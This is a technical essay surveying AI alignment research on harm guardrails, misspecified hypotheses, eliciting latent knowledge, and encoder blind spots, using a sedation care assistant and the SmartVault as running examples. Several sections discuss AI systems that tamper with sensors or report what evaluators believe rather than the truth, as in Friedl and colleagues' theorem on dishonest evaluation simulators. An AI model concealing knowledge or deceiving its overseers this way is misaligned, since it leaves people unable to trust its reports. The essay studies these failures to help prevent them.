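In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. They illustrate it with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. The member with the right theory may lose a vote, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't be higher than that.

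Some theories are more plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues pick the theory τ with the largest product P(τ|D) × P(harm|τ), where P(τ|D) is the probability of τ given the data D. They use that theory's estimate of harm, P(harm|τ), as the bound. The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most probable, given enough independent data from the same source. If a less probable theory then has a larger product, its estimate of harm must be higher than the true theory's.

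Suppose three theories about a sedation plan have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give chances of harm of 1%, 2% and 60%. The products are 0.005, 0.006 and 0.12, so the bound is 60% and the guardrail stops the plan. A probability-weighted average would be about 13%. If the system has no concept with which to express the third theory, that theory is missing and the other two probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The products are then about 0.006 and 0.0075, and the bound drops to 2%.

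Bengio and colleagues intend the theories to cover uncertainty about both the world and what "harm" means, so their scheme can include candidate interpretations. Their bounds require the true theory to have a starting probability above zero. They leave the question of how to collect data that are informative about harm to future work. If nothing in the data depends on consent, two theories that differ only on whether sedation without consent is harmful will predict the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not favour either.

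### What updating does when every hypothesis is wrong

One might hope that a Bayesian system with no right hypothesis would at least stay unsure. In general it doesn't. The statistician Robert Berk analysed this case in 1966. As evidence accumulates, belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses are least wrong. As Bengio and colleagues put it, these are the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. If the truth gives outcome x a probability of p(x) and a hypothesis gives it q(x), the relative entropy is

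D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

which is zero only when the two match.

Suppose that 70% of sedated patients wake up calm, and that the system has two hypotheses, which put the rate at 20% and 60%. Each patient who wakes calm multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Each who doesn't multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. The logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

0.7 ln 3 + 0.3 ln(1/2) ≈ 0.56

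per patient, which is also the difference between the two relative entropies (about 0.58 and 0.02). If 14 of the first 20 patients wake calm, even odds become 3¹⁴/2⁶, or about 75,000 to 1. The system is then almost certain of a hypothesis that is false.

The mistake is small in this case, since 60% is close to 70%. But the hypothesis that predicts best may not be the best at estimating harm. Suppose the 60% hypothesis gives sedation a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the 20% hypothesis correctly gives it a 90% chance. After those 20 patients, the products in Bengio and colleagues' rule are about 0.001 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.00001 for the 20% hypothesis, so the guardrail reports a risk of 0.1%. A shortlist based on probability can in the same way exclude the hypothesis with the higher estimate of harm.

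If two hypotheses are equally wrong, belief may not settle on either one. With a true rate of 50% and hypotheses of 30% and 70%, the odds wander like the running score in a game of coin tosses. After 100 patients, a typical gap is ten more outcomes of one kind than the other, which gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for one hypothesis. Later the odds may swing just as far the other way. Demski had this behaviour in mind when he argued that, without realizability, there may be no single best hypothesis on the list.

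### Methods with weaker assumptions

The smallest change to this assumption is to require only that one hypothesis be nearly right. Cohen and colleagues consider it infeasible in many real settings to include an exactly correct hypothesis. They find it plausible that if the best available approximation of the person rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either, but they haven't proved this.

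Small errors in a system's assumptions are more dangerous when it infers a goal from behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors about how people's goals lead to their actions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible policies in the same order. Their analysis assumes that the true reward is among those the system can learn.

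Szita and Szepesvári proposed a version of "knows what it knows" learning in 2011 for cases where no hypothesis is exactly right. Taylor and colleagues report that the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear hypotheses.

Conformal prediction doesn't require any hypothesis to be right. It outputs a set of possible labels for each case, and the set contains the correct one about, say, 95% of the time. Instead of realizability, it assumes that the order in which cases arrive carries no information. Taylor and colleagues think that 95% isn't good enough where a single error could be very harmful. A missing concept makes this worse because the errors may all affect the same people. If 5% of sedated patients didn't agree to sedation, an assistant that labels every sedation "acceptable" is right 95% of the time but wrong about every one of those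 patients.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, is the most ambitious of these approaches. Roughly, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the example of patients who wake calm, "the rate is between 50% and 80%" is true, although the exact hypotheses of 20% and 60% are both false. Suppose a plan gains 1 point if a patient wakes calm and loses 0.55 points either way. An agent that is sure of the 60% hypothesis expects to gain 0.05 points and goes ahead, while an agent that uses the range expects to lose 0.05 points in the worst case and declines. If the true rate is in the range, no plan will do worse on average than the agent's worst-case estimate.

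In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one supporter argues that such a hypothesis could model only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. Another commenter is fairly uncertain whether the approach will work for imitators that ask for help.

A worst-case guarantee based on partial descriptions still requires at least one of them to be true, and it covers only the variables the agent's goal depends on. An assistant could leave open whether each patient has agreed and plan for the worst, but only if it has a variable for consent and a goal that depends on it. If its goal depends only on "calm" and "schedule kept", the worst case is an agitated patient and a missed schedule, however many possibilities the descriptions leave open.

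## What ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge assume

If none of a system's candidate interpretations can express consent, its designers might try to query the system's world model about whether the patient has agreed to a plan before they approve it. Getting an honest answer is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), posed by Christiano and colleagues. They assume that the model has the relevant knowledge, and much of their work would not apply if it didn't.

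### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses as its main example the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system controls the actuators. Its core is a predictor, a network that uses recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video the second network rates highly.

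Some action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Such a sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, so the search would not reject the plan. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

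"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly. The paper therefore proposes adding a second output to the network, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The simplest plan is to train the reporter on cases where people can be sure of the answer, for example because a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

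This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator computes its answer from the predictor's own variables. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

In a toy version of the vault, let d be 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal and v be 1 if the video shows it there.

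| Case | d | v | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | 0 | 1 | no | yes |

If training covers only the first two cases, both reporters get every answer right, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. If people label some training cases wrongly, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

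Christiano and colleagues look for ways to favour the direct translator. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong. But one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, while still missing any trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

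Another idea is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the penalty would then favour the human simulator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives possible counterexamples to all the penalties it considers, though some look more promising than others. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case.

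All these methods try to make training produce the direct translator rather than its rivals, so they can work only if a direct translator exists. Let φ(s) now stand for the values of the predictor's variables in state s, and Z(s) for the fact in question. A direct translator is a function r with r(φ(s)) = Z(s) for every state s. By the two-line proof about indistinguishable states, such a function exists only if no two states have the same φ but different Z. If the predictor is uncertain, r can return a probability instead, but the predictor must still have variables relevant to the question.

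Christiano and colleagues come close to assuming that the predictor has learned the person's concepts. In their test case for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), both the person and the predictor reason with networks of linked variables, and each of the person's variables is expected to be a function of the predictor's. They use "ontology identification" for the part of ELK where the predictor's model corresponds in some way to the human one and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. If the predictor hasn't learned a concept, its model contains nothing that corresponds to that concept.

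### Seven signs that a model knows something

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. Instead, they list seven features which, taken together, would strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better:

1. The question is clearly about some fact Z in the outside world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. The two answers are very different.
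3. Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It would answer correctly in cases where people could work out Z, if doing so lowered its training loss.
5. Z matters to the training loss, so different outputs would have been best if Z had been different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation helps the model achieve a lower loss.
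7. In this case, the model's output scores much better than it would in a world where the answer it gave was the better one, and it does so because of that same feature.

Suppose a nurse asks the care assistant, whose only features are "calm" and "schedule kept", whether a sedated patient had agreed to it, and the assistant answers "yes" when the patient had not. The first three signs are present because the question is clear, "yes" and "no" are very different answers, and people know roughly how patients behave when staff sedate them against their will.

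The fourth sign could also be present if the assistant's reporter were a capable language model. The reporter might be able to define consent, discuss hard cases and pass an exam in medical ethics, but it would still need information about this patient.

The sixth sign is missing, so the seventh is too. A weak correlation between "calm" and consent wouldn't be enough. If half of all sedated patients had consented, and 3% of the others became visibly upset, the correlation would be only about 0.12. A reporter that inferred a lack of consent from visible distress would miss 97% of the patients who hadn't agreed.

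The list doesn't give necessary conditions for knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgement. But the sixth sign shows that for ELK to be possible on a given question, something in the model has to track the answer, and the model has to benefit from tracking it.

### When accurate prediction requires the concept

The predictor can predict the video correctly without knowing about the theft. In the toy vault, the diamond disappears from the video only if a thief takes it and leaves no picture. The predictor can therefore forecast every video using a single variable for "theft without a picture". This variable has the same value when the diamond is safe as when a picture hides the theft, so no function of it gives d.

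If the picture might later tear, the two cases could lead to different videos, and a predictor that treated them alike would make mistakes. Accurate prediction therefore requires a model to represent a fact only if it affects something the model has to predict, and only in as much detail as the prediction requires. The assistant may need to represent consent if it has to predict complaints, but not if its forecasts stop at the end of the shift.

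Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which an AI makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology without referring to individual people's beliefs or preferences. They assume one could translate those principles into predictions about individuals, and worry that training would produce a human simulator instead of the right translation. But there might be no right translation for a question about one patient, because principles can correctly predict how many patients on a ward will complain without determining which of them agreed to treatment.

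### Meeting ELK's success condition without informing anyone

Christiano and colleagues say a training method solves ELK if it produces a model that runs about as fast as an ordinary one, does its original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

The care assistant can meet the last condition and still mislead the nurse, because the condition restricts only what a model does with knowledge it has. The assistant has no information that makes "no" a better answer than "yes" for this patient, so it can answer "yes" without giving an answer it knows to be worse. It would also meet the condition if it answered "no" for every patient or chose at random.

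Ontology identification and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) assume that the model has the relevant information. This is reasonable when the problem is that a powerful system might hold back critical facts, since no training method can make a reporter reveal information that the model doesn't have. But a nurse who hears "yes" from an assistant can't tell whether it is reporting what its model represents, concealing it, or answering without any relevant information. A solution to ELK would rule out concealment, but the nurse still couldn't tell whether the model had any relevant information.

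Better training of the reporter could fix a wrong answer only if the model represents consent. Training could produce a human simulator in either case, because a human simulator needs only the predicted observations and a model of how people interpret them. If the nurse would infer agreement from a calm patient and a completed schedule, a human simulator will report that the patient agreed.

### Narrow elicitation and the miasma example

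Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which means getting correct answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The model doesn't have to explain unfamiliar concepts or settle borderline cases. They think this may be enough for safety, because people who are safe and free to grow wiser can leave harder questions to their future selves.

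Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while the people asking it questions blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because those people use the word to refer to the thing that makes people fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the AI shouldn't blame miasma, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy, because the human concept is a poor one.

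In this example, the people lack a concept that the AI has. In the reverse case, the doctors know about viruses, but the AI's model tracks only how stale the air is in each room. If a doctor asks whether a particular patient has the virus, the AI can only infer the answer from the air. It will do fairly well on a crowded ward, but it will miss someone who caught the virus outdoors. The question is narrow in the sense used in work on eliciting latent knowledge, since the doctor understands it and it has a clear answer. But the assumption that the model has the relevant concept is false.

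This matters because their broader plan depends on getting simple questions right. They want to tell the normal explanation for a reassuring video from abnormal ones, such as actors trained to look happy. The reporter doesn't have to describe the explanation, which may involve technology that nobody understands. But it does have to report that the explanation isn't the normal one, and it can't do that reliably if the predictor doesn't distinguish happy people from good actors.

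### How much overlap between concepts ELK needs

ELK allows the predictor to be arbitrarily alien, but also assumes that it knows about the diamond and uses this knowledge to predict. Some alignment researchers conclude that ELK depends on an overlap between human concepts and the predictor's, and that without one it has no solution. Their reason is that nothing natural, from a human point of view, would then separate a direct translator from a human simulator. To define the direct translator, one would already need to know everything the predictor knows. (The conditions for natural latents are one attempt to say when such an overlap must exist.)

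A stronger version of the claim requires that people and the predictor find the concept useful for roughly the same reasons. A person could follow a footballer's movements with a tracking device or by reading the sports news. Both methods usually give the right city, but the device works because people move continuously, while the news works because matches have dates and venues. If he secretly skips a match, the two give different answers. Similarly, a predictor that tracked the diamond through the owner's paperwork could wrongly place it in the vault until somebody reported it missing.

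A direct translator can exist even if the predictor doesn't use the human concept. A predictor that models every atom in the room may never group atoms into objects, yet the position of the diamond is still a function of where the atoms are. That function may be very complicated, and training may never find it. Here φ preserves a distinction, but the search fails to recover it. So the claim about overlap is too strong if it says that the predictor must itself use the human concept. At a minimum, ELK requires that the predictor's variables determine the answer. The overlap matters for a further requirement, that training can find the function that computes the answer from those variables.

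### Reporters that find a convenient interpretation

A reporter can also fail in a way that looks like honest translation. Training a reporter amounts to searching for a dictionary between English and the predictor's variables that makes the teacher's answers true, and many dictionaries may do this. A reporter might map "diamond" to a variable that has nothing to do with diamonds but happened to match the labels, then accurately report that variable's value. Critics of ELK cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. A search that is judged only by whether the teacher's answers come out true may therefore assign the predictor's variables whatever meanings achieve this, regardless of what the variables represent.

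A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a predictor has a million yes-or-no features that behave like independent coin tosses and have nothing to do with the diamond. With ten labelled cases, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every label, so about 977 of them will. With 40 labelled cases, the chance that any of them matches is about one in a million. But the reporter may also combine features. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of three. If the reporter answers "yes" whenever an odd number of the features in a set are on, about 150,000 of these sets will match all 40 labels.

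The natural reply is to add more labels and penalise complicated dictionaries. This should work when the right dictionary exists and is fairly simple, because the added labels eventually rule out the accidental matches but not the right dictionary. When the predictor lacks the concept, the labels still rule out the accidental matches, but there is no right dictionary to find. A human simulator may then remain, because it matches every label that people base on the video alone.

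One proposed alternative is to train reporters to imitate experts who study the predictor's internals, starting with small parts of the network and recording how each feature first developed. The labels would then depend on the structure of the predictor as well as on the state of the vault. The experts could also conclude that no part of the network tracks the diamond, which can't be recorded with only "yes" and "no" labels. But the approach depends on interpretability methods much better than today's, and the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

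### Whether several reporters would agree

Designers could train several reporters and trust an answer only if they all gave it. This has some promise in the standard ELK problem. If the predictor's variables are d and v, exactly two yes-or-no functions of the three possible descriptions fit the labels for the first two cases. They are the direct translator and the human simulator, and they disagree about the third case. A system that considered both would therefore stop and ask before carrying out a plan that hid a theft behind a picture, even if its designers didn't know which reporter was the direct translator.

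With v as the only variable, just one function fits the two labels, and it answers "yes" whenever the video shows a diamond. Every reporter that fits the labels therefore gives the same wrong answer in the third case. In general, reporters are certain to agree on a tampered case if the predictor gives it the same description as some untampered case and they all match a correct label for the untampered one. Reporters that read different predictors will also agree if each predictor gives the two cases the same description, as with reward models that have separate feature maps.

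In the SmartVault, the planned actions may separate the two cases, because the reporter receives them as input. Let u be 1 if the plan moves a certain screen. If no training plan moves the screen, the combination v = 1 and u = 1 has no label, so some reporters that fit the labels will answer "yes" and others "no". The system will then refer every plan that moves the screen to the designers, including one that uses it to shut a thief out. If the designers label many harmless uses of the screen "yes", the reporters will agree again, but they will also answer "yes" when the screen hides a theft.

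Reporters that match the labels by accident behave differently. If five of them depend on unrelated features, and each is as likely to answer "yes" as "no" in a new case, all five will agree only one time in 16. The system will keep asking questions, in harmless cases as well as harmful ones. Designers would probably add labels until the questions became rare, which would remove the accidental reporters and keep the human simulators.

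Human simulators may disagree if they model different people. If tampering would fool most viewers but not an experienced guard, a reporter that imitates the guard will report the tampering. If it would fool everyone, all human simulators will report that the diamond is safe. A missing concept therefore guarantees that reporters agree only where the descriptions match. Elsewhere, agreement is likely if training favours human simulators over other reporters that fit the labels.

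### Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the variables in an environment, including an agent's decisions and a utility that scores them. Arrows show which variables influence which, and arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before making it.

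They use one diagram for the true environment and another for what the agent believes about it. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, given the agent's observations o, the agent's own model makes no other value more probable:

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every value y′

A football referee who trusts an assistant's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. The same would be true of a care assistant that had a variable for consent but no evidence about individual patients. If it believed that 60% of sedated patients consent, it would honestly answer "yes" for every one and be wrong about 40% of them. Reporting the 60% would be more useful to the nurse, but Friedl and colleagues deliberately consider agents that give a single value.

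They prove that, under some further technical conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine Y. Rewarding such an agent for true answers therefore also rewards honest ones. But the developers often can't observe Y, so in practice an evaluator has to judge the answers, and the agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's best guess. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator believes. It corresponds to the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

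Their two main theorems cover an evaluator that makes mistakes during training and one that doesn't:

- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations would lead it to expect one answer from the evaluator and a different answer to be true. A robustly capable agent is one that acts optimally, by the standard of its training reward, in all the situations considered.
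- **Theorem 5.2.** If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.

The proof of the second theorem compares a goal that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals, and good performance doesn't show which one the agent has learned. Outside training, the evaluator makes a mistake, and the two goals require different answers.

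The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out strategies that aren't indifferent, such as those that examine an agent's internal computation. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of feedback.

Both theorems assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true environment. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside mismatched ontologies. The theorems also assume that every question refers unambiguously to one of the shared variables. They therefore concern agents that could answer honestly but might not.

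One could try to defend the assumption with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Friedl and colleagues use in their proofs. Roughly, the theorem is that an agent that acts almost optimally under every possible shift in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Such an agent would need a variable for consent if its reward depended on consent in the right way. But the care assistant's training reward may depend only on calm and the schedule, and nobody has tested the assistant under every possible shift. The theorem is little help in deciding whether a particular trained model is robust enough for it to apply.

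Friedl and colleagues leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Their definition of honesty doesn't cover this case, because P_A(Y = y | o) doesn't exist for a variable the model lacks. If every answer counted as honest because none contradicts the agent's beliefs, requiring honesty wouldn't protect the nurse. Requiring the agent to answer that it can't tell seems better, but the agent would then have to recognise that the question refers to something it doesn't represent, and the paper's definition of an answer allows only values of the variable. This problem doesn't arise for the evaluation simulator, because it needs to predict only what the evaluator will believe.

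### Extrapolating automatically from easy cases

There is a separate argument for doubting that any automatic method could solve ontology identification from a finite set of easy cases. It concerns a hypothetical method that takes a predictor and some labelled easy cases and always finds a reporter that is both safe and helpful. A safe reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and a helpful one answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

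Any "yes" from a safe reporter is correct, so the designers can add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. The method would then have answered questions that no person could, starting from a finite set of easy labels.

Proponents of the argument find this implausible, because extending a concept to a strange new case often depends on what people want from it. Their example is a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. If the robot did the same to a diamond, nobody would mind. A method that accepted the mirrored diamond but flagged the mirrored dog would need a lot of information about human values, and the easy labels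 contained only factual answers. They concede they have no formal proof that such a method is impossible.

Other researchers have raised several objections:

- Repeating the process can't create information. If the original labels settle a case, a good enough method could have answered it at once, and if they don't, no number of repetitions will help.
- Perfect safety is unrealistic, and small errors add up. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is only about 37%.
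- A reporter could be allowed to answer "ambiguous". The planner could then choose plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe, and nobody would have to decide what counts as a diamond in bizarre cases.

Proponents accept that repetition seems absurd and say this is why they doubt the method exists. They answer the last objection by saying that knowing which cases are ambiguous also takes knowledge of human values. That seems true of the mirrored dog but much less true of a stolen diamond, where people would agree on the answer if they could see behind the picture. The argument is therefore more worrying for unlimited extrapolation than for narrow elicitation.

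It also assumes that the designers can always find a predictor whose computation contains a simple, safe rule for some new case. No such predictor may exist when the inputs omit the relevant fact. In the care assistant, a reporter that answers "yes" for a patient who agreed to sedation is unsafe, because it also answers "yes" for one who didn't. A reporter that answers "yes" for neither is safe, but it mislabels the first patient. So for this question, no reporter based on these features can both fit correct labels and be safe, and the process can't get past its first round.

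### Tests with planted knowledge

Experiments on ELK need cases where researchers know what knowledge a model has, and one way to get them is to build the knowledge in. Friedl and colleagues call for more work with "model organisms", which are models made to have hidden knowledge so that researchers can test methods for extracting it. They cite earlier experiments on "quirky" language models as an example. Because the knowledge is always present in such models, researchers can use them to test whether a method recovers it, but not what the method does when the knowledge is absent.

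Testing the missing-concept case requires a second model that performs the same prediction task equally well without representing the fact. In the toy vault, one predictor would track the diamond and the other would track only "theft without a picture". Researchers would train the same kind of reporter on each predictor, using the same labels, and ask both reporters whether the diamond was still there after a theft hidden behind a picture. If both answered "yes" with equal confidence, the method would have failed to elicit the first predictor's knowledge, and researchers could not tell from the answers that the second predictor lacked it.

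## Experiments on agreement among models with shared features

Some pairs of pictures look different to people but almost the same to an image encoder. These pairs are the closest real equivalent of two indistinguishable states. Researchers have built such pairs and have also measured how often groups of reward models and language models make the same mistakes. These experiments find many shared errors, but much less evidence that the models lacked a concept.

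### Image pairs that CLIP describes almost identically

Many models that answer questions about pictures join a language model to CLIP, an encoder that learns by matching images with captions. The language model receives only CLIP's encoding of the picture. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically. They compared encodings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions and retains more visual detail.

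They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so random guessing would score 25%. Of the models they tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that. Scores below chance make sense if a model can't tell the pictures apart, because giving the same answer for both always gets one wrong.

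People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, and even GPT-4V scored more than 50 points lower. This compares people's score per question with GPT-4V's score per pair. Each wrong answer makes at most one pair wrong, so people got at least 91.4% of the pairs right, and scoring them by pair would narrow the gap by at most 4.3 points.

Newer encoders of the same type did somewhat better. Tong and colleagues tested ten encoders on matching pictures to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each of nine visual patterns. The original CLIP encoders scored about 20%. The best newer encoder scored 39.3%, and the largest, with five billion parameters, scored 33.3%. No encoder scored above 26.7% on the orientation pattern.

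The language models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP. For two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation with CLIP's scores across the nine patterns was above 0.7. Adding DINOv2's features to an earlier version of LLaVA raised its score on the paired questions from 5.5% to 16.7%, whereas sharper images raised it only to 6.0%. This difference is what one would expect if CLIP's features left out some visual information.

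However, CLIP already encoded much of the information. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with three models that use its encoder without changing its weights. They turned Tong and colleagues' questions into a choice between captions. CLIP got 14.0% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V got 50.0%. On a separate test of whether one object is left or right of another, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%.

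CLIP produces one summary of the whole picture and 576 descriptions of small patches. It matches captions using only the summary, which is also where Tong and colleagues measured similarity. LLaVA uses the patch descriptions. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA that used only the summary, it scored 8.7% on left and right, compared with 68.9% for a similar version that used the patch descriptions.

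Whether CLIP "lacks" orientation depends on which of its outputs count as φ. Even for the summary alone, these pairs don't prove erasure, because a similarity of 0.95 means the two summaries still differ. For the patches, most failures are better explained by CLIP preserving the distinction but not using it to match captions. The second encoder's success doesn't prove erasure either, since Li, Koh and Du got about as large a gain from LLaVA-1.5 just by making its answers depend more on the image. However, they studied only one encoder, and the best of their three models still failed on half of Tong and colleagues' pairs. Some of those pairs may involve details that CLIP does lose.

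More recent work gives further reasons for caution in interpreting similarity scores. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) finds that SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2 both give many pairs of pictures from the same class lower similarity scores than some pairs from different classes, so a cat can be closer to a dog than to another cat. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes almost empty pictures constructed so that OpenCLIP and DINOv3 match them to a chosen target. DINOv3 is the successor to the encoder that Tong and colleagues used to judge which pictures look different. These pictures are artificial, but they show that later encoders can still place very different images close together.

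Later models still give the same answer to different pictures. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and found that many kept their original answer after an edit to the picture made it wrong. It lists possible causes, including poor visual features, memorised text, low resolution and the way the model generates its answer. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some failures to the language model even when the encoder's description of the picture is adequate. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature.

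### Cautious planning around unfamiliar terrain

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues tested how a cautious planner handles terrain its designer forgot. A simulated robot has to cross a grid to reach a target. The designer writes a reward function for grids of dirt and grass, but the robot then runs on maps where 5% of the cells are lava.

The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Each candidate reward is a list of weights w, which gives a path the value w·φ, where φ is the path's feature totals. Let φ̃ be the average totals that the written reward produces on the training maps. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write that reward is proportional to

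exp(β w·φ̃)

where β is higher for a more competent designer. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero. A weight of −10 on lava therefore explains the designer's choice exactly as well as a weight of +10. The robot draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst case among them. Because some candidates penalise lava heavily, it goes around.

The cautious robot avoided lava when lava had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to these numbers using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report essentially the same results, with the cautious robot avoiding lava even without a lava feature. But lava wasn't a missing concept here, because it produced different numbers from the other terrains. Many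 candidate rewards that agreed about dirt and grass could therefore disagree about lava.

In another version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the designer's reward depended on the label. All the planners did much worse. A robot that follows such a reward literally can't distinguish a lava cell labelled "target" from a real target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the cautious robot's difficulties to a harder inference, since it had to explain behaviour planned from the labels using a reward that was linear in the original numbers. So this version doesn't isolate the effect of a missing feature either.

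They also warn that the method would probably fail if the features were just the colour of each cell. Suppose the red, green and blue values are (1, 1, 0) for a yellow target, (0, 1, 0) for green grass and (1, 0, 0) for red lava. A reward that is a weighted sum of these values must satisfy

value of lava = value of target − value of grass

If the designer values the target at 1 and grass at −0.2, every candidate that fits these values gives lava 1.2, which is more than the target. The features separate all three terrains, but no linear reward can express the intended goal. The candidates all lead to driving into lava because the designer allowed only linear rewards.

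Even when caution works, it makes the robot avoid everything its designer forgot, including good things such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

### Reward models from separate training runs

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from one pretrained network. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* had already suggested that a shared starting point might explain why such ensembles can perform worse than hoped. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the same language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which altered the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

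All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose differently more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models on a summarising task. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the summary an ensemble selected higher than one from the original system.

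| Selected by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it might have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those preferences also favoured the ensembles with different pretraining on this task. On a chatbot task, its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

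These results support the earlier point that separately trained networks can have usefully different features. They give less support to worst-case rules, since using the lowest score in the ensemble generally worked less well than using the mean or median.

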